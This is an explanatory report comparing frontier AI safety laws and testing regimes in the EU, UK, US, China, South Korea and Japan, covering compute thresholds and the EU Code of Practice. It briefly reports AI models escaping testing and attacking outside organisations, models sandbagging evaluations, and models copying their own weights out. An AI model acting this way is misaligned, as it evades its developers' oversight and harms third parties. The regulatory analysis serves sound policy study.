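# Frontier AI safety regulation in the United Kingdom and the European Union compared with other governments

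## Frontier AI, the regulators and the main instruments

Frontier AI safety regulation consists of the laws, agreements and testing programmes that governments use to oversee the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of it dates from after the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom, where governments and AI companies discussed the dangers of such models. The European Union has a binding law with fines, while the United Kingdom has an expert testing institute with no basis in statute. In the United States, the federal government relies on agreements with developers, but California and New York have passed laws. China, South Korea and Japan each have their own distinct national rules.

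### What a frontier model is

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on data rather than from rules that someone wrote out. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs are useful. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the summer of 2026, TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples. Such lists go out of date within months, and legislators need a stable definition. Several laws therefore use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model, with thresholds that vary by law.

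The other part of the definition is generality. A regulator can judge a spam filter on the one job it does, but a general-purpose model can draft a letter, write software and answer questions about virology, and its developer cannot list every use in advance. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a statute usually shortened to SB 53, defines the wider class of "foundation models" by their broad training data, general output and adaptability to many distinct tasks. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI models" for much the same thing.

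The company that trains a model (the developer, or "provider" in EU law) is often not the company that uses it. Some developers publish the model's weights, so that anyone can run or modify it. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that these open-weight models are hard to control after release.

### The harms at issue

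SB 53 contains one of the most exact descriptions of what safety oversight is meant to prevent. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in similar form.

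Weapons and cyberattacks are mostly problems of misuse, in which a person wants to do harm and the model supplies a skill that the person lacks. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic has said that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. These episodes made loss of control harder to dismiss as speculation, although neither, as reported, came near the scale in California's definition.

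Governments that say they test frontier models can be looking for different risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among large-scale harms. The US federal scheme of June 2026 selects models for review by their cyber capabilities alone.

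Biased hiring software falls outside the core of frontier AI safety regulation. If an employer uses a program that ranks women's applications too low, the harm comes from that particular use and falls on applicants one decision at a time, though the total may be large. An investigator can detect it by comparing outcomes between groups, and the employer can switch the program off and pay compensation. By contrast, a model that gives competent help with a pathogen is dangerous because of its own capability, whichever customer is using it. There may be no past cases from which to estimate the risk, and the harm could come in a single event that no payment would repair. Someone therefore has to look for the capability in advance, and the developer is best placed to do so or to let others do it.

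EU law treats the two problems separately. A guide to the AI Act in the National Law Review lists employment among the "high-risk" uses, whose main obligations start on 2 December 2027, while general-purpose models fall under separate rules that depend on the model's capabilities and reach. American state laws are similarly divided. Most state AI laws and bills concern bias, discrimination or consumer protection, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, whereas New York's new act concerns catastrophe. The two areas overlap somewhat, since fundamental rights appear on the Commission's list of large-scale harms and a hiring product may contain a frontier model.

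### Voluntary or statutory, before harm or after

Oversight is voluntary when it depends on the developer's consent, so a company that refuses a government's request for access to a model breaks no law. Oversight is statutory when a legislature has imposed duties and given an authority the power to enforce them.

Britain's arrangement is voluntary. The AI Security Institute tests models with developers' consent, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that this cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The US federal arrangement is also voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other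 trusted partners receive them. The order requires federal agencies to build this scheme but expressly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for companies.

In the autumn of 2026 several developers also signed an accord with the White House. They agreed to work with independent auditors, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that by early December they had accepted dates for some of the steps, including hiring an external auditor by 31 December. The deadlines make the developers' promises easier to check but don't guarantee that they will keep them.

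In practice, the line between voluntary and binding measures is not always clear. TechTarget reported that OpenAI held back the public release of GPT-5.6 for about two weeks in June 2026 at the US government's request. A company that sells to federal agencies may not feel free to refuse such a request. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Statutes can also be mild, such as Japan's AI law, which contains no penalties for companies. Signing the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but the duties it helps providers meet are law.

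The other distinction is between proactive oversight and liability or prosecution. In proactive oversight, a government tests a model or requires its developer to assess and reduce its risks before harm occurs. Liability and prosecution follow harm, when a victim sues for damages or the state charges an offender. Executive Order 14409 includes both kinds of measure, since it also instructs the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

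A regulator's fine for skipping a risk assessment is a proactive tool because it enforces a duty to act early. Unlike a damages award, it does not require a victim. Liability alone deters poorly where the damage would exceed anything the company could pay, or where the culprit is a criminal running a copied model. The drawback of acting early is that officials must judge harms that have not happened, and a wrong guess delays useful products.

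A government can be proactive through testing, through law, or through both. The United Kingdom tests models without a statute. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, their written policy on dangerous capabilities, but has no state laboratory to examine the models. The EU has binding duties and a supervisor that can evaluate models itself. Some legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom also want to combine testing and law. A bill that two members of the US Congress introduced on 10 November 2026 would make National Security Agency (NSA) review compulsory before a model's release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The British committee wants a new regulator, separate from the testing institute, that could delay or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select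 Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), argued for putting expertise first. He recalled that early laws against child labour in mills achieved little until the state created a factory inspectorate in 1833. The comparison is a good one, but it also supports legislation, because those inspectors had an act of Parliament to enforce.

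### The main bodies

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It has over a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan. A minister told Parliament that it would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025).

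The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It evaluates models by agreement with their developers, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its new formal name. The name presumably changed because President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", an order reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

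The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, leads supervision of generative AI services that companies offer to the Chinese public. Its concerns include political content as well as security.

### The instruments compared

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Binding on developers? | Date of effect | Supervising body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, rules for general-purpose AI models | Yes, with fines | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | AI Office |
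| United Kingdom | Testing by AISI under agreements with developers | No | Institute founded November 2023 | None; AISI is not a regulator |
| United States (federal) | Executive Order 14409 and its testing framework | No | Order signed 2 June 2026 | No regulator; the NSA decides which models qualify, and CAISI has a role in testing |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Yes, with civil penalties | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces |
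| New York | Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | Yes | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| China | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services | Yes | 15 August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Yes, with fines | 22 January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | A statute, but without penalties | In full from 1 September 2025 | AI Strategic Headquarters, which the Prime Minister heads |

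Several of these entries may not last. The White House declared its testing framework final on 3 August 2026 but did not disclose the document, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot say exactly what a participating company agrees to.

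New York's governor signed the final text of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both state laws could be preempted, meaning displaced by federal law. An order that Trump signed on 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. Such an order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress could override one. The federal proposals for frontier AI had not become law as of late November 2026, according to Tam, in *United States*.

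The British entry could change too. Narayan has said that the government will legislate "wherever necessary". Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before a parliamentary committee on 30 November (Cyprus Mail, *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*, 2026). He called for an international agreement on AI safety and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions no bill on frontier models.

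### Timeline

- 1–2 November 2023: Bletchley Park summit
- 1 August 2024: EU AI Act enters into force
- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety
- 3 June 2025: US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI
- 2 August 2025: EU duties for general-purpose models begin
- 29 September 2025: California's governor approves SB 53
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs the order against state AI laws
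- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect
- 22 January 2026: South Korea's AI Basic Act takes effect
- 27 March 2026: New York's governor signs the final RAISE Act
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409
- 27 July 2026: EU law postponing the high-risk rules enters into force
- 2 August 2026: AI Office enforcement begins
- 24 August 2026: AI Office sends its first requests for information
- 18 November 2026: British MPs publish *Guardrails for growth*
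- 3 December 2026: White House officials and signatories of the accord set dates for its first steps

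## Which models and developers each rule covers

The European Union applies its strictest rules to models above a training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations. The threshold in California, New York and South Korea is ten times higher, at 10^26. The US federal review and China's rules use other tests, and the United Kingdom has no legal threshold.

### The European Union's two levels

The AI Act's basic duties, such as documentation, apply to general-purpose AI models of every size. The Act defines these models by the range of tasks they can perform and sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Narrow models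 are not covered, whatever their size. The Commission's examples include models that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech or play chess. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once its training uses more than 10^25 operations. That figure is unchanged in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission describes the companies affected as a "small number of providers".

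Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that a model will reach it. Developers reserve computing power well ahead, so the notice can be due before training ends. In its notification, the provider can argue that the model is an exception, for instance by citing benchmark scores well below those of the best models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider cannot argue that safeguards have made a capable model safe. In the Commission's view, such a model still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are part of how the provider meets its duties.

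The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, so a company cannot be sure of avoiding the stricter duties by training with just under 10^25 floating-point operations. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the compute. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

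### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53 covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training such a model. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a wealthy group from avoiding the heavier duties by housing its AI work in a small subsidiary.

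The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, covered models that cost more than $100 million in compute. The amended act follows California's figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, also uses 10^26, as did a Utah bill that died in the state senate in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The 10^26 threshold goes back at least to President Biden's 2023 order, which used it for reporting.

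South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the training compute threshold to an enforcement decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations and adds conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is.

### Rules that do not depend on compute

Executive Order 14409 leaves the definition of a "covered frontier model" to a classified benchmarking process. Before the administration finished its framework, TechTarget expected the definition to focus on models that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on their own. Such a test would measure one danger directly, but a model that is poor at hacking and could help with a biological weapon would presumably not be covered. Officials can revise the test without a new law. Because the process is classified, however, outsiders cannot check whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

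China's Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a company that builds a model for research or internal use. They can therefore cover a basic chatbot but not a far more capable model that is never released. This scope suits rules largely concerned with public content, but it is poorly suited to addressing accidents during development.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI after training, describes British practice as based on benchmarks comparable to the EU's, but the British benchmarks have no statutory force.

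### Calculating training compute

For many language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (mostly the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

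A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore uses:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens uses:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

| Rule | Test | 1.8 × 10^25 model | 1.2 × 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10^25, or designation | Yes, by presumption | Yes, by presumption |
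| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | No | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same figures as California | No | Yes, if revenue is high enough |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26, with further conditions | No | Yes, if it meets the conditions |
| US federal review | Classified test of cyber capability | Depends on the test | Depends on the test |
| China, Interim Measures | Service offered to the public | Depends on use | Depends on use |
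| United Kingdom | No legal test | No | No |

The formula assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion per token, training it on the same data would take only 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips achieve. The European Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip. At half that speed, 10,000 of these chips would pass the EU threshold in about 23 days and California's in about 234 days.

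The rules on which computation counts toward the EU's systemic-risk threshold can matter as much as the formula for calculating it. A provider must include the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even the samples it discards. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

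The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. SB 53's definitions set no margin, which could cause disputes over models near the threshold. If the true total were 30% below an estimate of 1.2 × 10^26, it would be 8.4 × 10^25, and the model would fall outside California's law.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

Compute's main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas capability tests require a model that already exists. It also combines model size and the amount of data into one number. Regulators have some chance of checking that number from outside, because few companies make the necessary chips. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives this concentrated supply chain as one reason compute has served as a reasonable proxy, but adds that companies do not necessarily disclose or even track the exact amount they use.

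According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a threshold should be a strong predictor of a model's capabilities and risks. The evidence that training compute meets this standard has weakened. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A 10^26 threshold can therefore exclude some of the world's most capable models. Under California's SB 53, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above that threshold, but the law's pre-release reporting requirement applies model by model. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it is more likely to cover such models.

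A newer flagship model need not be larger than its predecessor. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute for pre-training, the large first stage of training, than its predecessor did, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Later stages of training also count towards the legal thresholds, so this comparison alone does not show whether GPT-5 was above or below them.

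Better algorithms are part of the explanation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, and would fall below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. The estimate is uncertain and the pace may change, but even a threefold yearly gain would cut the requirement to about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years.

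Fixed thresholds can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will pass 10^25 floating-point operations with models that are ordinary by then. The EU allows for this by defining high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models of the day, so a provider can argue that its model has fallen behind. But a model's help with a pathogen is no less dangerous because newer models are more capable. A regulator concerned with a fixed level of danger should lower the threshold over time, while one that wants to watch only the leading developers should raise it.

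The EU can update its criteria faster than California can. The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and the Act lists better algorithms as a reason to do so. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and each year after, but only the legislature can change them.

Training compute also misses improvements that come from running a model differently. A model that reasons for longer, or produces many answers and keeps the best, can do better without further training. *Beyond Training* compared several threshold rules and found that none attaches duties to the compute used to run a model, known as "inference" compute. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer could reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold. Their methods are using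 inference heavily, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an existing one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends counting inference compute too. That would reflect capability better, but it would make compute much less useful as an early measure, since a developer cannot know before release how much computing power its customers will use.

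Rules could instead cover models according to their tested capabilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already tie stronger precautions to capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. A legal version would need tests that regulators trust and that developers could not easily game. Regulators could also run these tests only after the developer had paid for and built the model.

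Revenue is easy to verify, but it measures a company's ability to bear the cost of regulation more than the danger of its models. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

Spending is closely tied to compute, but it also depends on market prices. SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to a California State Assembly analysis. On H100 chips running at half their peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. If the rental price fell below about $1.78 per chip-hour, the bill would no longer have covered a model just over the compute threshold, even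 though the model's capabilities would be the same.

A compute threshold works best as a first filter, provided a regulator can also add dangerous models that fall below it. The AI Act gives the Commission that power, but SB 53 gives no California agency an equivalent.

### Developers in other countries

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Offering access through a website, an app or a download can count as placing the model on the market, even if it is free. A provider based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU first.

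A developer that sells only to other companies can still fall under EU rules. Suppose an American developer supplies its model to an American software firm, which builds it into a product for European customers. The European Commission would treat the developer as the model's provider. If the developer had clearly excluded use in the EU, the Commission would treat the software firm as the provider instead.

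SB 53's definitions don't depend on where a developer is located, so as written they cover a developer in Paris or Beijing as well as one in San Francisco. California might struggle to enforce the law against a company with no business in the state. China's rules, by contrast, depend on where the users are.

The laws also differ on unreleased models. The AI Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, although a provider may have to notify the Commission of a planned release while the model is still being trained. A model that a company uses only internally can still count as being on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. California's SB 53 defines frontier models by their training, so it includes those that never reach the public. This is a strength of the law, because a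 developer can lose control of a model before releasing it.

### Open-weight models

Developers that publish their models' weights can have lighter duties in the EU, unless the model has systemic risk. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model, and foreign developers do not have to appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, since published weights reveal little about either.

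To qualify for the exemption, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it without paying. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The licence may include proportionate safety restrictions. A developer also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there. The 200-billion-parameter model in the example above would not be exempt under any licence unless its provider rebutted the presumption of systemic risk. SB 53 has no open-weight exemption, and its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying or modification.

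Under the Commission's guideline, anyone who modifies an open-weight model becomes a provider if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 1.8 × 10^25 model, the threshold is 6 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and the Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach this threshold. The rule exempts small firms that adapt a model for their own customers, but also anyone who uses little compute to strip the safeguards from a powerful model.

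### Models released before August 2025

Providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The text of *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which includes the 2026 amendments, still has that deadline. Later models have no grace period, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

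The Commission does not expect providers to retrain older models if they cannot establish what data the models were trained on, or if doing so would be disproportionately hard. Providers must disclose and justify any gaps in this information.

Frontier models go out of date quickly, so few of those with extra time are likely to be near the frontier by August 2027. But the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and applies the 2027 deadline throughout that model's life. A provider that keeps improving a model from early 2025 therefore appears to keep the extra time, even if the latest version is much more capable than the original.

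## What developers must do before and after release

The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks before release and for as long as a model stays on the market. California and New York mainly require large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. South Korea requires developers to manage risks throughout a model's life. The United Kingdom relies on promises companies made at two summits.

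Suppose that a company with annual revenue of $2 billion plans to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough to pass every legal compute threshold, and to release it worldwide on 1 June 2027. On 4 January the company reserves the computing power, so from then on it knows that the model will pass the EU's threshold. If it signs the EU's Code of Practice, its calendar looks roughly like this:

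| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 January 2027 | Last day to notify the European Commission |
| 15 February | Last day to approve a safety framework, four weeks after the notice |
| 22 February | Last day to give the AI Office the full framework |
| Early May | Internal and outside evaluators start the main tests |
| 1 June | Release; model report due at the AI Office |
| 1 December | First six-monthly update of the model report |
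| 1 June 2028 | Yearly review of the framework due |

### The duties in the AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the law as of July 2026, providers must document how they trained and tested the model and give the documents to the AI Office on request. They must also give firms that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Finally, they must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, for which the AI Office provides a template.

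Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. CSET notes that the Act is vague about what assessing and mitigating systemic risks involves.

The Code of Practice gives the details. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,400 people from industry, universities, civil society and governments took part, according to the European Commission. Two of the three chapters cover Article 53. They include a standard documentation form, a 14-day limit for answering firms that build on the model, and a ban on getting round paywalls to collect training data, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Safety and Security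 chapter covers Article 55 and is the longest.

### The safety framework

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides its safety chapter into ten commitments. The first covers the safety framework, a document in which the company explains how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, what safeguards it will need as its models become more capable, and who is responsible for each part of the work. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any of its existing models.

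The framework must describe whether and how governments or other outsiders influence the company's decisions to proceed. The AI Office would presumably want to know about cases like OpenAI's two-week delay of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

The Code also requires the company to choose points during training at which it will run quick tests, and to justify the choice in its framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates frontier models, schedules quick tests at every doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If the company counted only raw compute and started from the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, it would test the imagined model at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25.

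Another commitment concerns the company's own organisation. One accepted way to meet it is to assign oversight of systemic risk to a board committee and monitoring to an executive who does not run research or products. It makes sense not to give the monitoring job to a head of product, who has a reason to want an early release.

### Identifying risks and testing the model

Every signatory must analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company must then look for other risks its model could pose. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health and concentration of power. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers evidence from sources such as incident databases and expert interviews, and tests the model. It then estimates how likely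 and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a label such as "moderate".

A test can easily make a model look less capable than it is. The testers may write poor instructions or give the model too few tools, and some models may deliberately underperform when they detect a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code therefore requires testers to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and to give it the tools it is likely to have in real use. Testers should also have access to a version with few or no safeguards, if one exists. The Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate amount of time for testing most risks with most methods, so the company in the example needs a nearly finished model by early May.

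Both the company's own staff and independent outside evaluators must test the model. Evaluators are independent if they do not depend on the company financially and it does not control their conclusions. Under one of two exceptions, the company can go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

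The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must have no reason to expect new dangers from it. This saves a developer from repeating the full process for a small variant of an existing model. However, any model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference, even if it never went through the Code's process, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The imagined model would probably not qualify for this exception if it is more capable than its predecessors.

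### Deciding whether to release it

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company compares its test results with risk tiers defined in its framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. In METR's August 2025 draft, a model reaches a cyberattack tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security good enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before release, it would have to check the identity of customers who wanted the advanced hacking capabilities. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that the safeguards may not be sufficient.

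Suppose the imagined model solves 40% of the eight-hour challenges, ten percentage points short of the tier. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for weaknesses in the tests, later improvements to the model and the failure of safeguards. The company would have to explain why ten points was enough, or else treat the model as if it had reached the tier.

If the risk is not acceptable, a signatory must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The same rule applies to further development and to use inside the company.

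The Code lists examples of safeguards but lets the company choose among them. The company can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter the model's inputs and outputs, or give access to vetted customers first. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

The security rules are more exact. At a minimum, the company must protect the model's weights against insiders and against outside groups with resources comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. It must plan for a far better-funded attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service, only if it expects one. "Insiders" include AI models, which might try to copy their own weights out of the company. The listed measures include a register of every device that stores the weights, strong encryption and background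 checks on staff, but the company can replace any of them with another that achieves the same aim. A model is exempt if a more capable model's weights are already public, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

### The model report and the period after release

By 1 June the company must give the AI Office a model report. In it, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check the company's interpretation. The report must also contain any available reports from outside evaluators and a broad account of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

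Under the Code, the company can release the model without approval on the day it files the report. The AI Office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and provides an interim version. The public may therefore have been using the model for weeks by the time officials have read several hundred pages. The AI Office sees the framework earlier and meets with developers, which reduces this problem somewhat. The European Commission says the office held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers in the year before its enforcement powers began.

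After release, the company must watch for signs that its assessment was wrong. It can collect customer feedback, reward people who find flaws, and monitor public forums and known malware. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must report any serious incident it learns of to the AI Office, by a deadline that depends on the harm.

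A company must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model is unchanged or a more capable one will replace it within a month. If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the original justification, for example by giving it powerful new tools, it must reassess the risks and update the report before customers get the new version. These updates matter because developers often improve a model several times after launch.

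### What the public can read

The AI Office receives far more information than the public does:

| Information | Public | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Safety framework | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | Full text |
| Model report | A summary, on the same condition | Full text, apart from redactions that national security law requires |
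| Technical documentation | No duty to publish | On request |
| Serious incident reports | No duty to publish | Yes |

The national security exception could affect American developers. If a US agency tests a model and classifies the results, the company may have to leave them out of the report it sends to Brussels.

CSET criticised the Code's limited publication duties because they reduce outside scrutiny of how companies manage risk. Companies have good reasons to keep some details private, since a full account of a model's safeguards could help people defeat them. But the Code requires them to publish a summary only if "necessary", which lets them publish very little. California law partly fills this gap for the imagined company by requiring it to publish its framework on its website, where Europeans can read it too. That version need only cover catastrophic risks as California defines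 them, so it might omit harmful manipulation.

### Signing the Code or choosing another route

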